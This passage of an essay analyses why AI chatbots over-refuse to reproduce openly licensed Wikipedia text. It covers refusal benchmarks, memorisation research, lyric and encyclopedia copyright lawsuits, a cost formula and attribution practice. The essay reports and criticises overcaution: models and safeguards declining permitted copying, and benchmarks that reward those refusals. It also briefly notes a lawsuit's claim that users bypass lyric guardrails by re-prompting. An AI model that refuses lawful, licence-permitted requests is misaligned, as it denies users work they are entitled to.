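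GPT-4 Turbo refused most often, declining 53% of requests to repeat a passage, 19% of requests to translate one and 5% of requests to extract a sentence. It never declined to paraphrase. The highest refusal rate for any task among the other five models was 22%. Refusing to copy more often than to paraphrase is backwards for a Wikipedia article, because an exact copy carries fewer obligations than a close paraphrase.

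Five of the six models copied about as much with a notice as without one, and only GPT-4 Turbo copied less. The researchers saw this as a failure to respect copyright, but it also matters for openly licensed text, because a model that ignores "All Rights Reserved" may well ignore a line that grants permission.

In *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later showed 12 models that can read images pictures of protected text without a copyright notice. GPT-4o refused 91% of requests to repeat the text and 95% of requests to translate it. Claude 3.7 refused 22% and 3% respectively, and Gemini 2.0 almost never refused either. Claude had been the strictest model in the SHIELD tests a year earlier, so how often a company's earlier models refused is a poor guide to how often its next one will.

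Those rates are far higher than the 1.2% to 3.9% that Dai and colleagues found for Wikipedia pages. They chose the pages by searching for 421 social issues, including subjects that China censors, so the sample probably contains more sensitive material than Wikipedia as a whole. From mid-August 2025, if a model refused because of length, they cut the page to its first 19,000 characters and asked again, counting a refusal only if the model declined both times. The published averages may therefore understate how often a request for a full page fails at the first attempt. In its first run, GPT-4.1 refused 166 times, or for about 5% of the pages.

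Even 5% is far below 53% or 91%, perhaps because models treat encyclopedia prose as less in need of protection than a page of a novel. But the experiments also used different models, prompts and formats, so the gap doesn't show that any model recognised Wikipedia's licence.

### How much models can recall

When a model works from memory, a refusal withholds the text only if the model could have produced it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues measured how much 14 models had memorised of 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this at ten-character intervals throughout the book.

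The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly with length. If each of the 50 correct tokens has a 90% chance, the chance of getting all of them is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. To check that this threshold wasn't too low, they tested books published after the models' training ended and found nothing above it except copyright notices and popular quotations.

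The models had memorised little of most books and nearly all of a few. At a stricter threshold of 1%, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book, but less than 0.5% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. An earlier Llama model of similar size had memorised 25% of that *Harry Potter* book, and Pythia 12B, a smaller model, only 0.4%.

Models can also reproduce more of a text when the prompt is longer. Given 50 tokens of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B could continue passages that made up about 12.5% of the book. With 800 tokens, this rose to nearly 80%. A user who gives only a title may therefore see much less than the model has stored.

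None of these studies measured recall of Wikipedia articles, but some results suggest what to expect. Microsoft's Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could still continue famous quotations that appear in many places online. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) links word-for-word memorisation to text that appears many times in the training data, and *ParaPO* (2025) adds that larger models memorise more. The opening paragraphs of popular Wikipedia articles, which other websites often copy, are therefore good candidates for memorisation, while a long article about a minor river probably isn't.

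Copies of the same Wikipedia article also date from different years. A model trained on several of them could join a sentence from 2015 to one from 2023 and produce a paragraph that never appeared on the site, even though Wikipedia editors wrote every word.

Length also makes a complete article hard to recite without a mistake, even for a model that knows it very well. Take a hypothetical model that has a 99.9% chance of getting each token of a 1,000-token article right, given the tokens before it. Its chance of producing a perfect copy is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At 99% per token, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

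A model can also learn what an article contains without learning its wording. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models very often learn facts and styles without memorising the text verbatim. Wikipedia's style is unusually uniform, from the opening sentence that defines the subject to the order of the sections. A model could therefore write a convincing article, with mostly correct facts, that contains hardly any sentences from the real one.

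Some developers prevent recall on purpose. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models trained with Goldfish loss, a method that leaves selected tokens out of the training objective so that the model doesn't memorize long passages. In tests on texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly public-domain books, recall stayed at the baseline level no matter how often the model had seen them. Such a model can't recite a public-domain book even if it never refuses, and a test that only counted refusals would miss this limitation.

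### The missing category

Apart from the Wikipedia pages that Dai and colleagues used, these refusal tests have no separate category for openly licensed text. The researchers sort works by whether they are under copyright, so a Creative Commons text goes in the same group as a bestseller.

For example, the copyrighted material in the 2024 test by Xu, Li and colleagues includes a page of documentation for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. According to the notice they recorded, the page "is licensed under the Creative Commons", though their copy leaves out which licence. The page is copyrighted, but its owner has given permission to copy it. Their scoring still penalised models for repeating the page and rewarded them for refusing.

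The 2025 test has a similar problem. Its protected material includes documentation for the Transformers library, which Hugging Face publishes under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows copying. The researchers also built a safeguard, CopyGuard, that looks up a text's status online and warns the model if copying would be risky. The lookup returns either 1 for "In copyright" or 0 for "Public domain". For software documentation it also requests the licence's name, but the researchers don't describe any step where a permissive licence changes the outcome.

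With CopyGuard, Gemini 2.0's refusals of requests to repeat a text rose from 0.1% to 100%. The researchers found no false alarms in 80 interactions with text that wasn't under copyright. That check couldn't reveal a false alarm about Wikipedia, because a Wikipedia article is under copyright and CopyGuard would correctly classify it as copyrighted. The safeguard proposed in *SHIELD* has the same gap, since it lets a model quote freely only if a web search finds that the work is in the public domain.

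This flaw could also affect how models are trained, because developers use benchmarks to decide whether a change has improved a model. A developer who trained a model to do well on these benchmarks would be rewarding it for refusing to reproduce text whose owners want people to copy it.

No one has measured how often models refuse to recite a Wikipedia article or to copy out one they have just fetched. For pasted articles, the only figures are the upper limits from Dai and colleagues.

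### A test that would measure it

A better test would compare passages that are as alike as possible except for their legal status. Encyclopedias make this fairly easy, because different ones cover the same subjects at similar length. For a subject such as lighthouses, researchers could use these four entries:

| Legal class | Passage | Correct response to a request for the full text |
|---|---|---|
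| All rights reserved | Current *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | Decline, and offer a summary or short quotation |
| Open licence | Wikipedia | Supply it with credit and the licence |
| Public domain | 1911 *Britannica*, by a contributor who died before 1950 | Supply it |
| Status differs by country | 1929 *Britannica*, by a contributor who died in the 1960s | Supply it in the United States; elsewhere, check local law |

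The researchers would ask the model to reproduce each passage from three sources: its memory, a web page it fetches, and text pasted into the conversation. The correct responses in the table apply to the first two. Pasted text needs a separate standard because the user already has it. It is still the best test for over-refusal, since the model can reproduce it without a good memory or a working search tool.

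The researchers would score each reply separately for refusal, accuracy and attribution. For refusal, a person or a second model would record whether the tested model declined openly, gave a summary without saying so, or stopped partway, and whether it mentioned copyright. The researchers would also log any error code to tell a refusal by the model from a block by an output filter.

Accuracy needs a fixed original. For Wikipedia, this means one numbered revision of the article, because the live page may change during the test. A simple measure is the word error rate:

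error rate = (words replaced + words missing + words added) ÷ words in the original

If a model returns a 200-word passage with two words replaced, one missing and one added, the error rate is 4 ÷ 200, or 2%. When a model works from memory, the researchers should also compare its output with older revisions. Otherwise they would count a faithful copy of the article's 2023 version as full of mistakes.

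The attribution score would apply whenever the model supplied Wikipedia text. It would record whether the reply linked to the article, named and linked to the licence, and said so if the text was an excerpt or contained changes. A link to an unrelated page would count as a failure.

The most useful comparison is between Wikipedia and the current *Britannica*. Both entries are recent and under copyright, but only Wikipedia's comes with permission to copy. If a model refuses to reproduce both equally often, the licence probably isn't affecting its decision. If it refuses the 1911 entry just as often, it is probably reacting to any request for a long exact copy, regardless of copyright.

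Old and new encyclopedias also differ in style, which could affect the results. To rule this out, the researchers could write their own passages and randomly give each one a notice that either reserves all rights or applies CC BY-SA 4.0. Both notices could be true because the researchers would hold the copyright. No model would have seen the passages in training, so the researchers would have to paste them into the prompt or have the model fetch them, but any consistent difference in refusals would have to come from the notice.

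The test would need a large sample, because refusals of Wikipedia text may be rare. If a model refused none of 100 requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3%. Five refusals in 500 requests would suggest a rate between roughly 0.3% and 2.3%. Testing 500 passages for each combination of four classes and three sources would take 6,000 requests per model. The researchers should repeat some requests on different days, since GPT-4.1 changed its answer on some pages between rounds. They should also run the test in both the company's own app and its developer interface, where different system prompts may apply.

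Part of the material already exists. Dai and colleagues have published their 3,121 Wikipedia pages and recorded the exact revision of each one.

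## Why companies accept refusing too much

AI companies know that they block some lawful text. Anthropic acknowledges that its output filter sometimes stops users who weren't trying to copy anything. Companies tolerate these errors because reproducing text can get them sued, while a user who gets a needless refusal can only complain or switch to another product.

### The lawsuits

Most of the disputes combine claims about training, which concern copies the company made while building its model, with claims about output, which concern text the model gives to users. Only the output claims give a company a reason to refuse requests, because refusing doesn't undo the copying done during training.

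| Case | Training or data collection | Output | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, Concord and ABKCO v Anthropic (2023) | Copying lyrics to train Claude | Claude reproduces lyrics | Fair use hearings in October 2026 |
| The same publishers v Anthropic (January 2026) | Downloading from pirate libraries, and training | Claude reproduces lyrics | Judge dismissed claims in November 2026, and the publishers may amend them |
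| BMG v Anthropic (March 2026) | Copying lyrics to train Claude | Claude reproduces lyrics | Hearing due on 24 February 2027 |
| Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell v Anthropic (August 2026) | Downloading from pirate libraries, and training | Claude reproduces lyrics | Complaint filed on 28 August 2026 |
| GEMA v OpenAI (Germany) | Memorised lyrics inside the model | ChatGPT reproduces lyrics | GEMA largely won in November 2025, and OpenAI appealed |
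| Britannica v Perplexity (September 2025) | Copying web pages for a search engine | Answers divert readers | Complaint filed on 10 September 2025 |
| Britannica v OpenAI (March 2026) | Copying nearly 100,000 articles | ChatGPT reproduces and summarises articles | No rulings as of April 2026 |

The 2023 case led to the agreement on guardrails, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved in January 2025. Anthropic may change its guardrails as long as it doesn't "materially diminish" how well they work. If lyrics get through, the publishers can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and reply in writing with either a plan to fix the problem or a statement that it won't. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement left the training claim open. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that Judge Eumi Lee's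 decision to deny a preliminary injunction two months later therefore concerned only training.

The agreement makes it easier for Anthropic to tighten its filters than to loosen them, because only a looser filter could breach it. The agreement also has no procedure for reporting text that Claude wrongly withheld. Anthropic could exempt Wikipedia articles without weakening its protection of lyrics, but it would first have to make sure that users couldn't exploit the exemption.

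A company's guardrails can also help the copyright holders suing it. The publishers alleged that Anthropic had collected users' prompts and Claude's output while developing its guardrails. In October 2025 Lee ruled that these allegations, if true, showed that Anthropic knew of specific infringements by its users, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*. She let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic contributed to those infringements and profited from them. The publishers dropped these claims in April 2026.

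Both sides have since asked Lee to decide the main questions without a trial. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that training on lyrics is fair use. Anthropic also argues that when Claude outputs lyrics, the person who prompted it is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the examples. Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 without ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026).

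At a hearing on 30 October, Lee said she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. The publishers object to copies of existing lyrics and also to new lyrics that Claude writes, which a ban on verbatim reproduction doesn't prevent. Their lawyer counted nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months and argued that such lyrics could crowd the market.

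### Why examples of output matter

Publishers have a weaker claim that a model's output infringes copyright if they can't show a copied passage. In the second suit, which covers more than 20,000 works, Anthropic argued that the publishers hadn't given any examples of infringing output, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). Anthropic didn't ask Judge Lee to dismiss the claims about pirate libraries or training. On 4 November she dismissed claims in that suit but allowed the publishers to try again, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports.

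Anthropic is using a similar argument against the music company BMG. It argues that all six of BMG's examples come from a 2023 investigation, and that BMG itself describes newer models as having stronger guardrails, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Condé Nast Copyright Lawsuit Over Cohere's AI Training Advances* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a New York judge let news and magazine publishers pursue an output claim against the AI company Cohere, citing examples in their complaint. A strict filter can therefore help a company greatly in court, even if it also stops lawful copying.

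Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell allege in their complaint that Claude reproduces lyrics word for word despite Anthropic's guardrails, which users can get around by "simply 're-prompting'" Claude, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic* (2026). The Fable 5.1 system prompt appeared four days after they sued, and its instruction to keep declining reworded requests fits this allegation. That supports Willison's suspicion about the timing, though Anthropic could have written the instruction earlier.

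The sums in these cases are large because US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. The maximum is about $75 million for the 499 songs in the first case and about $3.1 billion for the 20,517 works in the second. But much of this potential liability comes from training and alleged piracy. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors in 2025 also concerned pirated books, so refusing more requests wouldn't have avoided it.

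### Lyrics in Germany and encyclopedias in New York

GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, won a judgment against OpenAI in November 2025. The Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by holding memorised lyrics in its model and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers, as TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports. The court decided that Germany's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text, covers neither act, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

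The court also made providers responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that this may in practice require rules that restrict output and filters that block copies. OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

The German case makes it harder to separate training from output. If memorised lyrics count as a copy inside the model, each reproduction is also evidence that the copy exists. A filter can reduce that evidence without removing the copy.

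Encyclopaedia Britannica has sued over text that closely resembles Wikipedia's. Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster allege that OpenAI copied nearly 100,000 articles for training and that ChatGPT gives users full or near-verbatim copies, according to The Washington Times (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Encyclopaedia Britannica v OpenAI Inc* (2026) listed no motions or rulings as of April 2026. The two companies had already sued the AI search company Perplexity for copying their pages to power its search engine (Bloomberg Government, *Britannica, Merriam-Webster Sue Perplexity AI Over Scraping*, 2025).

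When a model refuses to reproduce an article, it usually offers a summary instead. Britannica's complaint against OpenAI covers summaries too. Britannica argues that they take readers away from its websites, according to Piracy Monitor's *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster say OpenAI uses their content as clickbait*. Replacing an article with a summary may therefore reduce a company's legal risk without removing it. If the article is from Wikipedia, the company is also withholding text that it had permission to copy.

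### The decision as a formula

A company that considers only its own costs and benefits should refuse a request when:

p × L > V

Here p is the chance that the answer infringes copyright, L is the company's average loss when an answer does infringe, and V is what the answer is worth to the company compared with refusing. L can be far below $150,000, because copyright owners never learn about most individual answers. Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even point, V ÷ L, and the company should refuse when p is greater than that.

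Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is $10 and V is $0.20, so the break-even point is 2%. The company receives 1,000 requests for the full text of an article, of which 700 are for Wikipedia articles and 300 are for articles whose owners reserve all rights. For simplicity, assume that every copy of a reserved article infringes and that one in every 1,000 copies of a Wikipedia article does.

If the company can't tell the requests apart, p is about 30%. Each answer has an expected loss of about $3, or 15 times its value, so the company does best by refusing all 1,000 requests, even though about 700 are lawful. Knowing the source changes the result:

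| What the company knows | p | p × L | V | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | 30% | $3.00 | $0.20 | Refuse |
| The user named a Wikipedia article, and the model writes from memory | 1% | $0.10 | $0.20 | Answer |
| The system fetched the page from Wikipedia | 0.1% | $0.01 | $0.20 | Answer |

The company doesn't need a perfect way to recognise Wikipedia text. If it fetches and supplies the 700 Wikipedia articles, it gains 700 × ($0.20 − $0.01) = $133. Each reserved article that it supplies by mistake costs $10 − $0.20 = $9.80, so the exception is worth having if the company mistakenly supplies no more than 13 of the 300 reserved articles, or about 4%. Checking the address of a fetched page should easily meet that standard, but taking the user's word might not.

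If L were $1,000, even the fetched page would have an expected loss of $1, and the company would refuse that too. A company that a music publisher has just sued may well assume a loss that large.

But a company would probably lose less from a mistake with Wikipedia text than from a mistake with lyrics. US law generally reserves the $150,000 awards for works that the owner registered in time, and few volunteers are likely to register an article that other people keep editing. CC BY-SA 4.0 also limits the risk from leaving out the credit, because it restores the licence if the user fixes the violation within 30 days of discovering it. That risk fell further in September 2026, when a federal appeals court ruled in Doe v. GitHub. According to PayAuthors, the court treated a model's output as a new work from which nobody had removed copyright information.

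V can be small for a company because the user can open Wikipedia in another tab. It also leaves out most of what the user gains. If an answer is worth $1 to the user and $0.20 to the company, the company will refuse when it expects to lose $0.50 by answering, even though the answer is worth more than that to the two together.

### The case for caution

A company's lawyer could defend a ban on reproducing any article, including Wikipedia's, with four premises:

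1. A model can't confirm where a text came from.
2. Users may misstate a text's legal status, by mistake or on purpose.
3. Copyright law varies by country, and one chatbot serves many countries.
4. Wikipedia contains some text that isn't free to copy.

The company needs the risk of a copy being unlawful to be below the break-even point, and it already accepts some risk whenever its model writes anything. If the lawyer concluded that the company should refuse every time because it can never be certain a copy is lawful, he or she would be applying a stricter standard than the formula.

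A model that writes from memory usually can't identify which document its words came from. If a user asks for "that famous article about lighthouse keepers", the output might match a magazine story. Naming a Wikipedia article makes this less likely, but the model could still switch to another source's wording partway through. This uncertainty is some reason to refuse to reproduce text from memory, but almost no reason to refuse when the system has just fetched the page from Wikipedia's own site. Ordinary software can check the page's address and the licence stated on it, so the model doesn't need to recognise the prose.

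Someone could paste in the opening of a paywalled story, say that it comes from Wikipedia and ask for the rest. This could work on a model that writes from memory, since researchers use the openings of texts to extract memorised passages. A request by title is harder to abuse, although a newspaper story and a Wikipedia article can share a title. A company could let its model supply Wikipedia articles requested by title but decline to continue passages it can't identify.

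When the system fetches the page itself, it doesn't have to rely on the user's claim that the text comes from Wikipedia. A user could add a song's lyrics to a Wikipedia article and then ask the chatbot to fetch it, but that user would already have the lyrics.

Courts may disagree about who is responsible when a user lies. Anthropic argues in California that the user is the direct infringer, but the Munich court expects the provider to prevent infringement. A company that operates in both places can't rely on blaming the user.

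Fair use and the length of copyright vary between countries, which is a good reason for caution with a novel or a long quotation from a newspaper. Wikipedia's licence reduces the problem because it grants the same permission worldwide. Even the German ruling on lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models is less threatening here, because OpenAI had no permission to copy the lyrics, whereas anyone may copy Wikipedia's text with credit. This is true whether the model recalls the text or fetches it. National law still matters for the few passages that the licence doesn't cover.

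Wikipedia passages that aren't freely licensed are a greater risk when the model writes from memory than when it fetches the current page. From memory, it might recite a paragraph that editors deleted years ago because someone had copied it from a book. A freshly fetched page reflects such deletions and normally marks where quotations begin and end. Some undetected copying will remain, as it does for everyone who republishes Wikipedia.

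For fetched pages, the lawyer's argument applies to little beyond these occasional passages. For recalled text, uncertainty about the source is a reason to be careful, especially when the user supplies an opening and asks for the rest. It is a weaker reason to refuse a request for a named article, particularly if the company can fetch that article instead.

### What over-refusal costs

A refusal is a small inconvenience to a reader who only wants to see the article, because Wikipedia is free and easy to find. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants the model to do something with the text, such as translate it or lay it out for a screen reader. At the 1.2% average rate that Dai and colleagues found for GPT-5, a developer who processes 3,000 Wikipedia pages would have about 36 refusals to find and fix, though only some of them would be due to copyright.

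A substitute may not give the user what they need. In an example from Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises the video game character Sonic and draws a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison tried the same request and also got the axolotl. An axolotl is a poor replacement for a child who loves Sonic, but the refusal does protect the rights of Sonic's owner. When a model replaces a Wikipedia article with a summary, the user loses the exact wording and the article's authors gain no protection that they asked for.

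Refusals can also mislead people about the law. ChatGPT cited a company rule when it referred The Decoder's tester to OpenAI's policy, but Claude 3 Haiku misstated the law when it called *A Tale of Two Cities* copyrighted. A refusal that calls a Wikipedia article copyrighted is harder to correct, because the statement is true but omits that the licence allows copying. A teacher who trusts that refusal might not print the article for a class.

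Unnecessary refusals also make openly licensed works less useful. In *Wait, not like that*, the writer and Wikipedia editor Molly White argues that it shouldn't matter whether a child learns a fact from Wikipedia's website or through ChatGPT, and that authors who put up paywalls or registration forms to keep AI companies away from their work often shut out the people they wanted to reach. A chatbot's refusal has a similar effect on readers, but the company imposes it after the authors have given permission.

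Some volunteers may still prefer the refusal. White describes contributors' discomfort when large companies profit from their unpaid work and give nothing back, and warns that uncredited answers leave readers unaware of a project they might have edited or donated to. A refusal that sends the reader to the article could do more for Wikipedia than a copy with no credit. But models often offer a summary instead, and a summary without a link gives the reader neither the article's text nor a way to find it.

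## How a model could supply Wikipedia text within the licence

A chatbot with a search tool can already open a Wikipedia article, copy its text and link to it. To supply the article within the licence, it has to take these steps in a sensible order, and its output filter must not block the result.

### From the request to the page

The system first has to work out which text the user wants, because several articles can share a title. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) describes a mix-up between two people in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Musk's AI company generates with its language model, Grok. One article credited Adair, a journalist, with the 19-year minor league baseball career of a player with the same name. Wikipedia has a separate article about each man. A chatbot that finds two matching articles should ask the user which one they want. It should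 also check that the page's address belongs to Wikipedia, since sites that copy an article may have changed it.

The next step is to check the licence. CC BY-SA 4.0 covers what the volunteers wrote, so the system mainly has to look for exceptions, such as a quoted song verse or text marked as coming from another source. It can keep a short quotation where fair use or a similar rule allows it. Otherwise, it can leave the quotation out, mark the gap and print the rest.

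The system should fetch the current page, even if the model could recite the article. Recalled text may contain mistakes or sentences that editors have since removed. A fetched page also has a revision number, so anyone can check the copy against the version it came from.

Copying the text is best left to ordinary software. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* (July 2026) describes two ways of quoting a fetched page. Claude's Citations feature divides the source into chunks and inserts the relevant ones into the answer word for word. Models from the French company Pleias write out the quotation themselves, which is more flexible but can't fully guarantee that it matches the source. Insertion is better for a whole article, because the model only has to pick the page and section, and the software pastes in the text. The company running the model can then exempt the inserted text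 from its output filter and still check everything the model writes.

The last step is to add the credit. Creative Commons recommends giving the title, author, source and licence. Wikimedia's own attribution framework covers AI assistants and lists the source, title and link among the essentials. A link to a Wikipedia article can replace its list of authors, but the answer should still name the licence.

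Leading models with search tools gave no credit in more than 30% of their responses, according to a study led by the AI Disclosures Project and cited by Creative Commons. The researchers attributed this to design choices as well as technical limits, and concluded that full credit is feasible with today's systems.

### Three complete answers

Suppose that Wikipedia has a two-sentence article about Port Ansel Lighthouse, an invented place, and a user asks for the full text. This would be a complete answer:

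> Port Ansel Lighthouse is a disused stone tower on the north side of Port Ansel harbour. Its keepers lit the lamp by hand every evening until 1931, when a storm destroyed the harbour wall.
>
> *From the Wikipedia article "Port Ansel Lighthouse" (version of 3 December 2026), CC BY-SA 4.0.*

The article's title would link to the article, and the licence's name to the licence. The date is optional, but it helps a reader find the same version in the article's history. Because the text is unchanged, the answer doesn't need a note of changes and the ShareAlike condition doesn't apply.

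If the user asks for the article in French, the answer needs a fuller credit:

> Le phare de Port Ansel est une tour de pierre désaffectée, située du côté nord du port de Port Ansel. Ses gardiens ont allumé la lampe à la main chaque soir jusqu'en 1931, année où une tempête a détruit la digue du port.
>
> *Machine translation of the English Wikipedia article "Port Ansel Lighthouse" (version of 3 December 2026), CC BY-SA 4.0. Any rights in the translation are available under the same licence.*

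The first sentence of the credit identifies the text as a translation, which counts as a change. The second meets the ShareAlike condition. It refers to "any rights" because some countries may not recognise copyright in machine-produced wording.

A user who asks for a shorter version could receive this:

> Port Ansel Lighthouse is a disused stone tower. Its keepers lit the lamp by hand every evening until 1931.
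>
> *Shortened version of the Wikipedia article "Port Ansel Lighthouse" (version of 3 December 2026), CC BY-SA 4.0.*

Cutting two phrases takes so little creativity that the result may not be an adaptation. The credit line works either way, because it includes a note that the text has been shortened and the licence for all of it.

The model still has to cut carefully. Without the words "by hand", the second sentence would suggest that the lamp went out for good in 1931. The article doesn't say that, and the lighthouse could have switched to an automatic lamp.

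### Refusing and then paraphrasing

A model that declines to copy the article might offer to put it in other words instead:

> Port Ansel Lighthouse is an abandoned stone tower on the north side of the harbour. Its keepers lit the lamp by hand every evening until 1931, when a storm wrecked the harbour wall.

The longest run of words this version shares with the original is six, so a filter that blocks eight-word matches would let it through. But it repeats every detail in almost the same order. This paraphrase may be harmless, because two plain sentences contain little that copyright protects. If a model reworded a 5,000-word article in the same way, the result would also keep much of the article's selection and arrangement, and could well be an adaptation.

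A model that presents the text as its own wording to avoid a copyright problem is likely to leave out the credit and licence that a shared adaptation needs. That omission may breach a licence that would otherwise have allowed the copying.

The paraphrase is also less useful, because the user can't quote it as Wikipedia's text and it can slightly change the meaning. For example, changing "disused" to "abandoned" suggests neglect, but a disused lighthouse may have an owner who looks after it.

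### When a link or a summary is better

Someone who only wants to read an article is usually better off reading it on Wikipedia. The page has the pictures, tables and references that a plain-text copy loses, and it shows corrections as soon as editors make them. A link is especially useful for an article about a current event, which may change several times in an hour.

A short original answer is better for someone with a single question. If a user asks whether Port Ansel Lighthouse still works, the model can reply that it is disused and link to the article. The licence doesn't require credit for a fact, but the link lets the user check it.

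A user who asks for the full text probably needs the exact words, perhaps to quote them or read them offline. If the article is very long, the chatbot can supply it one section at a time and say how much is left.

### Why text from memory is harder to credit

In its March 2026 brief on attribution, Creative Commons points out that a link may not account for everything in a summary, even when the system fetched the text. A system that summarises a news story can easily link to it, but the summary may also contain information that the model learned in training.

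Training text is harder to credit because a model doesn't consult it when answering. It is also hard to measure how much any single document in a very large collection affected an answer. A developer could credit the whole collection or list the websites it came from, but a list of millions of addresses would mean little to a user. The developer may also know only a page's address, not who made what is on it, and one page can contain an article by one person, comments by another and pictures by a third.

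Researchers are trying to trace answers to their sources. One approach is to remove a source, rerun the system and see whether the answer changes. Creative Commons notes that doing this for individual passages could take hundreds of runs per answer.

Another method, influence functions, estimates the effect of removing a training document without retraining the model. The full calculation needs a table that relates every parameter to every other. For a model with 3 trillion parameters, the table would have this many entries:

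(3 × 10¹²)² = 9 × 10²⁴

Nobody can store a table that large, so researchers use approximations, which can be fairly accurate for small models but quickly become unreliable as models grow. Even a correct result might identify a training document with no author's name.

A request for a named Wikipedia article doesn't require any of this. To check the model's recitation against the article, software has to fetch the article, and it could then print the fetched text instead.

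### Whether ShareAlike reaches the model

A company may also worry that using Wikipedia's text will require it to release its whole model, or everything the model writes, under CC BY-SA. *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024) examines this question, mainly under European Union law. Its test is whether protected traces of the original text remain.

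They describe a trained model as a collection of data points and think it is unlikely to count as an adaptation, as long as the data contain no such traces. Most output also falls outside the licence, because it reflects only general ideas or styles. But if an answer reproduces protected parts of a ShareAlike text, the ShareAlike condition can apply to it.

The report came out in June 2024, before the Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright by holding memorised lyrics in its model. If higher courts agree, a model that has memorised Wikipedia articles may contain protected traces after all, but that wouldn't settle whether the whole model is an adaptation.

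Copyright exceptions take precedence over the licence's conditions. Szkalej and Senftleben think that the EU's exception for text and data mining could cover all the copying involved in training, unless the copyright holders opt out. An answer that qualifies as a quotation or parody may also not have to follow ShareAlike. Since exceptions differ between countries, ShareAlike could apply to an output in one country but not in another.

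Szkalej and Senftleben's reading of the licence supports putting CC BY-SA on the French translation of the lighthouse article. Under Creative Commons' rule of thumb, an adaptation needs some creativity of its own, which a machine translation may lack. Szkalej and Senftleben consider that too strict and argue that keeping protected features of the original is enough for a work to count as an adaptation. They draw on an EU court ruling that a parody doesn't need an original character of its own.

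They also argue that the company behind a chatbot may share responsibility with the user who asked for such output. They compare the company to The Pirate Bay, a site that helped people find pirated files. The EU's highest court held that the site was itself communicating the works to the public. They advise passing the licence terms on to users, possibly by making them accept the terms before the system answers. For a named Wikipedia article, a credit line that links to the licence is a much simpler way to tell users about the terms.

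Developers who want to train only on text they have permission to use have handled Wikipedia in different ways. *Wikipedia's political bias*, a 2025 research column in The Signpost by Clayoquot and Bayer, discusses several projects. One group trained its Comma models partly on Wikipedia but released them under the Apache licence, which has no ShareAlike condition. A user asked whether that was allowed and had received no reply almost two weeks later.

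The KL3M project left Wikipedia out of its training data. The Wikimedia Foundation had told its researchers that a general notice to customers wouldn't be enough, because the notice had to reach everyone who received the content. The researchers didn't treat this as a definitive reading of the law, but they preferred to avoid the risk.

A third system, SILO, also keeps Wikipedia out of training but puts it in a separate store that the model uses when it answers. This works well for article requests because the text comes from a known source.

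A chatbot can supply the lighthouse article before these disputes are settled, because the credit line meets the licence's conditions for that text whatever courts decide about the model.

### Grokipedia's copies

An AI company has reused Wikipedia text under the licence on a large scale in Grokipedia, which launched on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles. According to Adair, Grok copied hundreds of thousands of articles from Wikipedia, as the licence permits, and then added material from elsewhere.

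Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded almost the whole site within three days of its launch and compared it with English Wikipedia. They searched each page for a footer stating that the content "is adapted from Wikipedia" and naming CC BY-SA 4.0. The pages fell into two groups:

| | With the notice | Without the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 496,058 | 385,139 |
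| Average similarity to Wikipedia | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Public log of Grok's changes | Yes | No |
| Terms for reuse | CC BY-SA 4.0 | Same as for the Grok chatbot's output |

The notice meets most of the licence's requirements. It names the source and the licence, and the word "adapted" indicates that the text may differ from the original. PolitiFact found that many of the pages it reviewed also linked to the Wikipedia article. Plagiarism Today's *Grokipedia* (2025) complains that the notice is in tiny text at the bottom of the page. That makes it easy to miss, but the licence allows any reasonable way of giving credit, and Wikipedia also puts its own licence notice in the footer.

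The pages without a notice are harder to judge. An average similarity score of 0.77 doesn't prove copying, because the score compares the meaning of short passages, and two people writing separately about the same subject would also produce similar passages. If Grok wrote a page from other sources, that page doesn't need to credit Wikipedia.

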